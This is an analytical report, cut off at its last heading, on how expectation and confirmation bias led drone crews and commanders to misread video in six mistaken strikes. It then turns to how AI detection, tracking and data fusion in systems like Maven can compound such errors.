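More detail sometimes helps. Cerar (2011), in *Examining the Impact of Increasing Location-Based Information Fidelity on Command Center Decision-Making*, found that a more detailed display of where field teams were improved situation awareness, and also improved performance when the workload was very low or very high. It may also have encouraged commanders to micromanage. The result may have been better because Cerar's display combined some of the information for the viewer, whereas the players had to combine it in their heads.

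### How expectation fills in a blurred image

People tend to rely on the video alone, rather than the radio or the chat, partly because it draws more attention. Movement, colour and distinctive shapes stand out in a way that a line of text does not, and zooming in fills the screen with a single object. In one simulation, novice operators watched a street on video for human targets while also looking for changed symbols on a map. Doing both made them worse at each. When events came faster, they missed more changes on the map but got better at spotting people in the video. This fits the idea that busy viewers favour the picture, although scenes with people may simply be easier to process than abstract symbols.

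Viewers still have to interpret the picture, which may give them little information. *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* reports that viewers often failed to recognise people they knew, and that only three of the seven participants whom the researchers had filmed recognised themselves. Viewers misidentified familiar people less often in moving footage than in still images, apparently because the moving footage made them more reluctant to commit to an identification.

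Expectation can influence such a judgement. In the second experiment in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, researchers led people to expect that a faint pattern would be present or absent, then asked whether they saw it. The average criterion, a measure of how much evidence someone wants before answering yes, was 0.246 when people expected the pattern and 0.602 when they did not, so expectation made them more willing to report it. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell a display with the pattern from one without it, did not change significantly.

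Viewers who say yes more readily make more correct detections and more false alarms. Assuming, for illustration, a sensitivity of 1 on the standard scale, this shift in the criterion would raise correct detections from 46 to 60 percent and false alarms from 14 to 23 percent. A viewer who expects a rifle could therefore find more real rifles but also see more that are not there, without becoming any better at recognising a rifle.

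People show the same tendency when they look for other people. *I see moving people* reports an experiment in which participants watched moving dots that sometimes traced a walking human figure, with visual noise added. Researchers told them that a figure would appear in either 75 or 25 percent of the displays, but the true share was always half. The expectation biased what participants reported, especially when the noise was heavy. At the heaviest noise, some may have stopped relying on what they saw and answered according to the percentage. A screener who types "possible weapon" may likewise be reporting what seems likely more than what is visible, and the person who reads the message cannot tell which.

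Training does not remove the problem. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* points out that radiologists, who read images for a living, sometimes interpret scans according to what they expect and make mistakes when the expectation is wrong. It is hard to say how far this applies to military analysts, because few researchers have studied people who watch video for threats. A 2025 review, *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, found only four studies that compared trained personnel, such as police officers and camera operators, with lay people, and one of them had eight participants in each group.

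Several habits of thought can create the expectation. Suppose a crew is following a car in a city where a car bomb exploded last week. The bombing comes easily to mind, so the crew overestimates how likely another one is (psychologists call this availability). The car looks like the one in a training scenario, and the crew judges it by that resemblance without asking how many ordinary cars look the same (representativeness). An early tip sets a starting estimate, and the crew adjusts it too little when better information arrives (anchoring). Confirmation bias then affects where the crew points the camera and how it interprets whatever the car does next.

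A crew is right to let a reliable tip shape what it expects to see, because an unclear object in the driver's hands is then more likely to be a weapon. But the crew makes a mistake if it counts the tip twice, by seeing a weapon partly because of the tip and then treating the weapon as independent proof that the tip was right.

### Five cues and one car

Some arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the car starts with a 1 percent chance of being a threat. While the crew watch, the driver stops at the roadside, makes a phone call, lifts a long object into the boot, turns back the way he came and parks near a junction. Each of these cues should change the odds as follows:

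odds after = odds before × (chance of the cue if the car is a threat ÷ chance of the cue if it is not)

A 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. If each cue is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from another driver, five cues multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. The odds become 243 to 99, which is a 71 percent chance. But ordinary drivers may behave almost the same way. If 60 percent of attackers and 50 percent of other drivers would make a phone call at this point, the call multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. Five such cues multiply the odds by only about 2.5.

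| Cues seen | Chance of a threat if each cue is worth 3 | Chance if each is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 21% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 45% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.5% |

At 2.5 percent, about 40 out of every 41 cars that behaved like this would be harmless. The crew who arrive at 71 percent may have seen everything correctly, including the long object and the phone call, but they are wrong about drivers they are not watching. To give the call a value of 3, they must believe that only 20 percent of ordinary drivers would make one, and they cannot check this from the video.

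Even cues that really are worth 3 can mislead if they share a cause. A plumber fetching a length of pipe might do all five things on that one errand. The last four cues would then add nothing to the first, and the chance would be 2.9 percent.

Anchoring can also keep an estimate too high after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a tip raises a crew's starting estimate from 1 percent to 20 percent, and they then learn that the tip concerned a different car. They should go back to 1 percent. If they only go back to 10, the same five weak cues raise the estimate to 22 percent.

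Suppose a soldier who knows the street sends a message that the driver is a local plumber, and that such a message is ten times as likely if the car is harmless as if it is not. The message should bring the crew's mistaken estimate down from 71 percent to 20. The estimate stays at 71 if they never read the message (narrowed search) or if they read it and dismiss it (discarding), so a researcher who records only their decision cannot tell which happened. The 71 percent already includes overweighting, because the crew gave each thing they saw on the screen a value of 3 when the correct value was 1.2.

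### Losing the skill of judging without the sensor

To know that a cue is worth 1.2, someone has to know how people in that place usually behave. Soldiers who patrol a district pick this up by talking to residents and seeing the same streets at different hours. A drone crew who see the district only from above may learn its traffic patterns well but not know why people stop where they do.

Relying on a sensor may also erode people's skills. Someone who always lets the camera show where the danger is gets less practice at questioning vague reports, working out a location from a description, or noticing that accounts conflict. The loss would go unnoticed until a sensor failed and the crew had to judge from the radio and a map.

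Direct evidence for this kind of loss of skill is lacking. The fire commanders narrowed their search within a single exercise, and the men on patrol slowed down within 2 km, far too soon for a skill to have faded. Both results concern attention, which can recover as soon as someone switches the screen off. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same crews without video at intervals over months or years, and compare them with people who had kept practising without it.

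## What did investigators find after strikes based on misread pictures?

After a mistaken strike, investigators can question the people involved and read their messages, and can sometimes establish whether a decision-maker dismissed a contradictory report or never received it. US and Israeli inquiries into six strikes between 2009 and 2024 established this at least in part. In some cases, another unit of the same army had the information that would have corrected the mistake. In others, the information reached the crew but no one beyond them.

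### Firewood at the al-Samouni house

On 4 January 2009, during an offensive in Gaza, Israeli soldiers ordered about 100 members of the al-Samouni family to gather in one relative's house. Early the next morning, five of the men went outside to collect firewood. Officers viewing grainy drone images in an Israeli war room mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. A projectile killed two of the men, and within five minutes two or three more projectiles hit the house. The attack killed 21 people, according to Krebs's post for Articles of War.

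The battalion on the ground knew that soldiers had ordered the family to that house, so the army already had the information that could have prevented the attack. Israeli investigators found that the commander had misread the image but did not look into why, and their findings do not make clear whether anyone in the war room knew about the order or asked. Misreading the firewood can explain the first projectile, but the later ones hit a building full of people, mostly women and children, so it also matters who the commander thought was inside.

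A UN fact-finding mission led by the judge Richard Goldstone had concluded that the attack intentionally targeted civilians. Goldstone withdrew that conclusion in a newspaper article while the Israeli inquiry was still open, and accepted that a commander had apparently misread a drone image. In May 2012 Israeli military prosecutors decided against legal action, finding that nobody had killed the family knowingly or with haste and negligence that amounted to a crime.

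### Four boys on a beach

On 16 July 2014 Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas members would meet at a compound in Gaza harbour. They had hit a container there the day before, suspecting that it held ammunition. At about 4 pm drone operators saw several figures run into the compound towards the container, and took them for Hamas fighters. The first missile killed one of them, and a second hit three others as they fled along the public beach. All four were boys of the Bakr family, aged 10 and 11. Four more children were injured. The drone team had counted only three or four figures, which suggests that a narrow field of view had left the rest out.

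Journalists at a nearby hotel could see that these were children, but they had no link to the drone team. The army could have checked its belief that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone except Hamas out of the compound, but nobody seems to have used the drone to do so. After the first missile, the operators radioed that they were unsure where the compound ended and that firing on the beach might endanger civilians. Nobody appears to have answered before the second missile. The operators were worried about bystanders, but still regarded the running figures as fighters.

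A naval intelligence officer testified that a child and a man run differently, and described "a feeling we hit adults". The only visible sign anyone cited was that the figures moved "swiftly", which fits boys on a beach, or anyone running from a missile, at least as well as it fits trained fighters.

An expert who reviewed the video for the Israeli state found it very difficult to tell that the figures were not adults. This supports the claim that the operators acted in good faith, but it undermines the state's other claim, that the forces had used the video to make sure no civilians were present. If a 10-year-old looks like a man on the screen, the video can rule out children only when the beach is empty.

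The military closed the case in June 2015, judging the decision by what the approving officer could see from the air. The Attorney General rejected an appeal in 2019. In April 2022 the High Court of Justice turned down a petition after the state showed the judges confidential intelligence without the families present.

### Three cars leaving a warehouse

World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, had agreed its movements with the Israeli military before its convoy set out in Gaza on the night of 1 April 2024. Drone operators watched the charity's trucks drive to a warehouse and saw a gunman on one of them. When three cars left the warehouse, an officer believed that Hamas gunmen were inside, partly because someone had got into a car with a bag that was mistaken for a gun. The drone hit all three cars within about four minutes and killed seven aid workers. The cars had the charity's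 logo on their roofs, but the drone's camera did not show it in the dark.

According to the Israeli military's findings, published four days later, the operators did not know whose cars these were. Officers had not read messages explaining that the aid workers would leave by car. This was therefore a case of narrowed search rather than discarding. The gunman on the truck was probably real, because the trucks had armed local guards. The serious mistake was to transfer the suspicion from the trucks to the cars.

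The military dismissed two officers, reprimanded three of higher rank and called the strikes a serious violation of its own procedures. Mark Binskin, a former chief of the Australian Defence Force, examined the inquiry for the Australian government. He too concluded that the forces had not knowingly attacked the charity, though he depended on the Israeli military for access to much of the evidence.

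### Uruzgan: reports that reached the crew

At Khod, by contrast, the drone crew did receive contradictory reports, and the transcript published by the Los Angeles Times records their reactions.

The three vehicles carried men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, people with medical appointments and families visiting relatives, according to Geographical Imaginations. The Predator crew took them for Taliban fighters and interpreted almost everything they saw to fit that belief. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. The crew took a warm patch in the back of a truck to be "all their guns". When people got out without rifles, the crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles.

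The screeners first reported a child at 05:36. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. Yet two minutes earlier, the pilot had immediately passed on their report of a possible weapon. After the radio message about "two possible children", the children were discussed again when the vehicles stopped for repairs at about 07:30. The air controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the sensor operator suggested about 12, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The screeners then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

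The information about children therefore did reach the captain's side, but in a form that no longer gave much reason to hold fire. The screeners share responsibility. They had revised the count of children, had themselves reported possible weapons, and during the stop had counted 21 men of military age and no women, although there were women in the vehicles.

The screeners were more clearly right about where the vehicles were going. Two fighter jets flew over shortly before 07:00, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The crew and the controller wondered whether they were circling round to attack the troops from the side. At 07:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be circling round for an attack. The mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada answered that it was too soon to tell. Nine minutes later the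 coordinator mentioned to the crew that the men might have called off an attack, but did not add that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving. The coordinator dropped the idea as soon as the pilot asked whether the vehicles were turning south.

Nobody passed the screener's assessment on to the controller. The pilot later told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat was the "conservative" call because it kept the troops safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing. The crew had read and answered the screener's message, so this is the clearest example of discarding among the six strikes.

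The special forces command post at Kandahar could have stepped in, since it had the video and the chat. At 05:36 it logged a report from the captain that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. Two minutes earlier, the pilot had mentioned one possible rifle over the radio. Nobody made another log entry for two hours. The officer on duty had been in the post for three weeks and did not wake his superiors. His replacement, who arrived at 07:35, could see that the vehicles were moving away and fetched a military lawyer, who got there shortly after 08:00. At 08:20 the special forces commander at Bagram telephoned, and his counterpart at Kandahar understood him to want the vehicles hit.

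The captain had requested aircraft as a precaution, using a special forces term for troops who expected contact with the enemy. That meaning was lost as the request was passed on, so the helicopter crews believed that troops were already under attack.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army investigation, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that this was not an attacking force. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces in the country, had reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The Air Force crew had received the harshest criticism, but the *US Air Force Statement on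 Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) stressed failings in communication, experience and decision-making on the ground as well as in the air.

Holder (2022) offers a harsher interpretation in *Compliance Trap*, arguing that those involved had already decided that a strike was desirable and looked for weapons and "military aged males" to make it justifiable under the rules. The transcript partly supports this. At 05:38, before the helicopters had taken off, the controller reported that the captain wanted to let the vehicles come closer and then "take out the whole lot of them". The crew also said openly that they hoped to see weapons. But the captain waited for hours, and McHale credited him with "tactical patience". Others had softened some reports and left out others before the information reached him, so his motives are harder to infer than the crew's.

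### Kabul: eight hours with a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, as US forces were evacuating people from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghans. Warnings of further attacks followed. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, later said that more than 60 intelligence reports had arrived in the 36 hours before the drone strike, and that some conflicted with the drone footage. The transcript of his press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) is the main source for the timings. A white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan (The Intercept, 2021), was one of the most frequent details in the reports.

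On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. At 08:52 a white Corolla stopped there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for a California-based aid group. The strike cell, a team in Qatar that directed the surveillance and the attack, tracked the car for the next eight hours. At 16:53 a Hellfire missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

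Much of what the team thought it was seeing is public because The New York Times sued for the records of Central Command's own investigation and obtained 66 partly redacted pages. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) compares those pages with what the newspaper's reporters learned from Ahmadi's colleagues and family.

| Time | On the video | What the team took it for | What it was |
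|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | The car stops at the compound, and a man there hands over a bag | A meeting with ISIS-K | Ahmadi collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| During the day | Stops around the city, with men getting in and out | An "erratic route" meant to avoid cameras | Lifts to and from work, and errands |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Several men load the boot with care | Explosives | Probably containers of water |
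| 16:51 | A gate closes behind the car, and someone runs in the courtyard | A staging point and an accomplice | Ahmadi arriving home |
| 16:53 | A large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

The bag mattered because the bomber at the airport had used a computer bag three days earlier. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, led a second investigation and explained that the resemblance "wasn't lost on people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

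Other coincidences followed. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs at the aid group's office, and at about the same time a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The intelligence had also mentioned a motorcycle, and the drones showed one near the car. These reports matched the video, but a man who spends his day driving colleagues around and making deliveries will match many reports, and the team had more than 60. McKenzie said that US forces had tracked a lot of other people that day, but nobody as closely as Ahmadi, so they had little chance to learn how suspicious another Corolla would have looked if they had watched it for eight hours.

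Some of the intelligence was right. The next day, attackers hit the airport with rockets launched from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where Ahmadi had made his first stop. In Said's view, the intelligence was probably correct, and the mistake was to connect it to that particular house and car.

#### The report of a delay

Shortly before the strike, new intelligence indicated that the attack on the airport would not come until the following day. The team went ahead because it was worried about losing the car. Khan attributes the report of a delay to a single interviewee in the Central Command investigation, and it is unclear whether the person who gave the final order had heard it. If they had, going ahead was an example of discarding information, though not necessarily an unreasonable one, because a car bomb would still have been a threat a day before the planned attack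 and a white Corolla is easy to lose in Kabul.

The delay offered time, which the team badly needed to examine the courtyard. The team had watched the car for eight hours, but the car had been in the courtyard for only about two minutes when the missile hit. Trees, an overhang and high walls hid part of the scene. One analyst noticed movement from the house but had no time to react. The strike cell reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. When Said's investigators later reviewed the last two minutes of video without that time pressure, they found evidence of a child at the compound.

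A CIA drone was also following the car and recorded children, possibly inside it, moments before impact. The released pages mention a drone outside military control but not what it recorded. Even within the military, the support teams that operated the surveillance equipment could give the strike cell context only through a chat system, much as the screeners in Florida had 11 years earlier.

McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the team had checked the video against all available intelligence. At the same briefing, he said the team had lacked "the luxury of time" to study the target's pattern of life, meaning how someone normally behaves over days or weeks. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* contrasts his first remark with Said's conclusion that the short timeline made careful analysis difficult. Both generals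 have a point, since eight hours is a long time to follow a car but too short to learn that its driver does much the same thing every working day. The released pages record no attempt to check the number plate or identify the driver, although redactions could hide one.

#### After the missile

The mistaken belief about the car persisted after the strike. Within 20 minutes, several officials knew that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Two to three hours later, after a frame-by-frame review, analysts concluded that three children had died, and an officer told two of the top commanders in Afghanistan. Central Command nevertheless announced that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. A later update said the explosions might have caused some, but did not mention the children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,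 called the strike "righteous".

The fireball helped sustain this belief because it seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. Experts consulted in the first investigation disagreed about what had caused the fireball. On 10 September The New York Times reported that it had found no evidence of explosives, and a week later McKenzie acknowledged that the strike had been a mistake.

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Said found no violation of the law of war and accepted that those involved had believed they were stopping an attack. He acknowledged the advantage of hindsight, telling reporters that the strike cell had the same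 data but only hours to absorb it, while he had weeks (Vergun, *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*). The Pentagon disciplined nobody (Baldor, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, 2021).

Hina Shamsi, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer for the victims' families, told Khan that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". That fairly describes parts of the Uruzgan transcript, but it fits Kabul less well, because the analysts there seem to have seen what they feared. One told investigators that the risk of failing to prevent an attack "weighed heavily", and another felt sure afterwards that the team had saved countless lives.

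### Kunduz: when the equipment failed

An AC-130, a large crewed gunship, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, killing 42 patients and staff of Doctors Without Borders. Although the aircraft was not a drone, the attack shows what can happen when people who depend on sensors and data links lose some of them.

The gunship could no longer send video, email or electronic messages when its crew was told to support ground troops against Taliban fire from a "large building". The crew believed that they were under threat themselves, so they flew a wider circle than planned, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the building's coordinates, the sensor pointed at an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres to the south, which was the hospital.

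At this point the crew had a good chance of catching the mistake. The navigator questioned the distance between the field and the compound. The television sensor operator turned the sensor back to the original coordinates and this time found another large structure. It looked rather like a county prison and was the intended target. The operator also pointed out that nobody at the first compound was doing anything hostile.

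The crew asked the ground force for a better description and was given a perimeter wall with several buildings inside it and an arch-shaped gate. They looked at the hospital again, saw a gate with a covered overhang, discussed whether it counted as an arch, and decided that it did. A working video link would have let someone on the ground see the picture and say that it was the wrong building. Without one, both sides relied on a description vague enough to fit the hospital.

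It was about 2 am, and the infrared sensors could not show the red markings that identified the hospital. The hospital's coordinates were the most important piece of contrary information, but NATO investigators could not establish whether the crew or the US special forces commander had them available at the time.

US investigators listed 12 technical failures, along with poor communication and coordination. The military took administrative or disciplinary measures against 16 people but opened no criminal investigation. Krebs, writing for Articles of War, links the attack to the erosion of judgement in forces that rely heavily on technology. But the crew used judgement when they noticed the discrepancy, went back to the coordinates and asked for help. They then relied on the weakest evidence they had to decide, which a crew with little experience of sensors could also have done.

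### Limits of the evidence

These six strikes include all four of Krebs's cases, and the other two were also mistakes, so the sample still leaves out decisions that went well. Nobody has published how many times crews read similar video correctly, whether they then fired or held back. Without that count, it is impossible to tell whether the six mistakes came from something like 100 decisions, which would be alarming, or 100,000, which would be an impressive record.

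The true number of mistakes is also unknown. According to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 military reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, and its reporters found hundreds more deaths that the documents left out. The reports involve flawed intelligence and hurried targeting as well as misread pictures, so they cannot be used to count the misread pictures. A Central Command spokesman, asked about the files, told the newspaper that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world", through incomplete information or misinterpretation, but the statement does not indicate how often they happen.

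The six strikes are probably also unusual in how much outside attention they drew. Reporters were staying beside the beach where the Bakr boys died. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and international organisations employed many of the victims in Kunduz and all of those in the World Central Kitchen convoy. A strike based on a misread picture in a remote valley, with no outside witnesses, is less likely to lead to a detailed inquiry, or to any inquiry. The sample may therefore exaggerate the problems of strikes in cities and near aid workers, and miss mistakes typical of other places.

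Most of the findings also come from the armed forces that carried out the strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Where are the Detailed Pentagon Reports Like the One on the Kabul* (2022) contrasts how little they usually disclose with the Pentagon's briefing on the airport bombing, where officers used videos and a laser pointer to show reporters the attack second by second. The public got a one-page summary of Said's inquiry into the drone strike. An honest misreading is also a convenient conclusion for a military, especially in the al-Samouni case, where the alternative was that soldiers had attacked civilians on purpose.

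The inquiries are still useful. Only the military had the chat logs and could question the crews, and McHale used that access to produce a file more damaging to his own side than most outside criticism. But the quality of the inquiries varies widely. Researchers can follow the Uruzgan crew almost minute by minute, whereas for the al-Samouni house they have little more than the conclusion that someone misread a grainy image.

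Hindsight makes confirmation bias especially hard to establish. If Ahmadi had been carrying a bomb, the same list of stops, bags and careful loading would have looked like good detective work. To show bias, an investigator needs evidence that people treated information differently depending on whether it suggested a threat. The Uruzgan transcript shows this, because within minutes the crew accepted the screeners' report of a possible rifle and disputed their report of a child. The released pages on Kabul come close, since they show the team taking one innocent action after another as a threat, but they do not show how it handled observations that seemed harmless at the time.

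## What changes when software labels the picture or builds it?

In the six strikes above, people looked at video and decided that what they saw was a rifle, a bomb or a fighter. Software can now suggest such labels. It can process far more video than a team of screeners could watch, combine the results with other information and put them on a map. A commander may then see a symbol for a hostile vehicle without looking at the vehicle.

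### From video to map symbol

Suppose a drone films a pickup with four men in the back. The software first detects the men by searching each frame for pixel patterns like those in its training images, which people have usually labelled by hand. It draws a box around each match. A common tool is the convolutional neural network, a program that passes small filters over an image to find edges and then combines the edges into larger shapes. The later steps work only with the boxes. If one of the men is too faint to get a box, the software leaves him out instead of marking him as a doubtful case, and the later steps register only three men.

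The software also gives each box a score for every class on a list that its developers chose. It usually displays only the highest score, so someone who sees "truck 0.81" doesn't see that "ambulance" scored 0.15. The software can only report classes on the list. If the list includes rocket launchers but not firewood, the wood that the men carried at the al-Samouni house could only get the wrong label or none.

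A score of 0.81 means an 81 percent chance of being right only if developers have checked that boxes with this score are right 81 percent of the time, and that result may not hold in another country or in a dust storm. The score also covers only whether the object is a truck, not who is driving it. Whoever sets up the system also picks a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, an object that scores 0.49 gets no box, while one that scores 0.51 gets the same kind of box as one that scores 0.99. Lowering the cut-off finds more real objects but adds more false ones, the same trade-off a human viewer makes by saying yes more readily.

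Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about a fictional strike, includes notes on the technology that armed forces use. In the story, four people are loading trucks, and software labels them military-aged males because of their size and gait. In the infrared example given earlier, an adult was only three pixels taller than a child. A label based on such an image can look much more definite than the image itself.

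Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the pickup keeps the same number. When it passes under a bridge, the software uses its speed and direction to predict where it will come out. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in four seconds out of sight, and another car may be close to the predicted spot. If the software picks the wrong one, that car is given the pickup's number and its history of suspicious stops. Israeli officers made a similar mistake without software when they transferred their suspicion from the World Central Kitchen trucks to the cars.

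The software then merges the track with other data, such as phone locations, intercepted messages and old reports. In Airwars' story, the system rates residents from 1 to 10 and classifies anyone with a 7 or more as a member of the enemy force. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. A one-point difference, between 6 and 7, determines whether the system classifies a resident as a civilian or a fighter. If an analyst's report repeats a tip, the software can count the tip twice by treating the two as separate sources that agree. A crew can also count a tip twice.

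Finally, the result appears on a map. In NATO symbols, a red diamond means hostile and a yellow symbol means unknown. A broken outline can mark a suspected enemy, so the map can show some doubt if somebody records that doubt. But the diamond does not show what the men were doing or which steps led to the hostile label.

Small doubts can add up from one step to the next. The percentages in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at another more likely.

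| Step | What the software or its records imply | Chance that this is right | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | There is a vehicle here | 98% | 98% |
| Class | It is a pickup | 90% | 88% |
| Tracking | It is the same pickup as an hour ago | 90% | 79% |
| Merging | The suspect's phone is in it | 80% | 64% |
| Stored record | The phone still belongs to the suspect | 85% | 54% |

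No single step looks bad, but the whole account has only a 54 percent chance of being right. The red diamond would look the same if that chance were 99 percent.

Huelss (2024), in *Transcending the fog of war*, calls this kind of change "de-visualisation". Huelss argues that the US military is moving towards a way of fighting in which human sight is no longer the ultimate basis of knowledge, and that people lose control as a result. The argument fits a commander who has only the map better than one who can click on the diamond and watch the video, though a commander with hundreds of diamonds to review may not have time to do so.

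The older way of working was not very reliable either, and merging has advantages. Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, promised in 2019 that working with AI would bring a "massive increase in situational awareness" and reduce human mistakes. In two of the Israeli cases, a shared map could have helped a great deal if someone had entered the right information. It could have shown the war room that soldiers had gathered the al-Samouni family in that house, and the drone team that the three cars belonged to an aid group.

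### Ten targets among 10,000 vehicles

A detector can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because real targets are rare. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through a district and 10 of them are real targets. The software flags 95 percent of the targets, which gives about 9.5 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,990 vehicles, which gives about 200 false alerts. Fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 209 alerts are correct.

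The formula used for the five cues gives the same answer. An alert is 47.5 times as likely for a target as for another vehicle (95 ÷ 2), so it is far stronger evidence than any of the five cues. But the odds start at 10 to 9,990, and multiplying them by 47.5 raises them only to about 1 to 21.

A manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 98 percent accurate, since it classifies about 9,800 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. Software that never flagged any of those vehicles would be 99.9 percent accurate. To judge an alert, a commander needs to know how common targets are in the area the software is scanning.

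| Real targets among 10,000 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The same detector could therefore be useful on a road used by an armoured column but nearly useless as evidence that one car in a city is a target. Testing it on images with many targets would make it look much better than it would be in the city.

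A human check raises the share of alerts that are right. If a reviewer keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and throws out 90 percent of the false ones, about 9 true alerts and 20 false ones remain, so 31 percent are right. This assumes that the reviewer can tell the two apart. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred pixels as the software may make the same mistake about a warm patch or shadow, in which case the check helps much less. Experiments have tested whether people actually correct a machine's label.

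Published figures for military software are rarely detailed enough for this calculation. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for such software, and the current version may do much better. They also don't include how often Maven flagged harmless objects, so readers cannot work out how many of its alerts were false.

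### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video with software. Palantir's Maven Smart System now does much more. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes how it combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Work that used to take hours or days can take minutes. The system can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them, taking into account fuel and munitions. As of March 2026, it also used large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarise documents.

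Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly during 2026. In September, a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent 2026) describes wider licensing for the Marines from 1 October. Many of these users probably have nothing to do with strikes, because Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

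Stanley also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That could make contradictions easier to spot, since an analyst no longer has to search several databases that do not share information. But a wrong entry can also reach everyone at once, and fewer people will be using another system that might expose it.

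### An old entry and a school in Minab

Users know that a symbol for a moving car goes out of date within minutes, but an old entry for a building can look sound because the building hasn't moved. Each entry has several dates, including when a sensor took the picture, when an analyst decided what it showed, and when someone last approved the entry. If a reviewer approves it without getting a new picture, the approval date becomes recent but the evidence is no newer. For example, if 1 percent of military sites changed to civilian use each year and nobody updated the list, about 96 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years.

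On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. So this was probably not a drone strike, but it shows what can happen when a stored picture replaces a current one. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

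The picture had once been accurate. The New Arab reports that in satellite images from 2013, the school building and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base were part of the same compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Some US analysts had apparently noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to US officials cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that Central Command officers then worked out the coordinates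 for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

#### How far was the software responsible?

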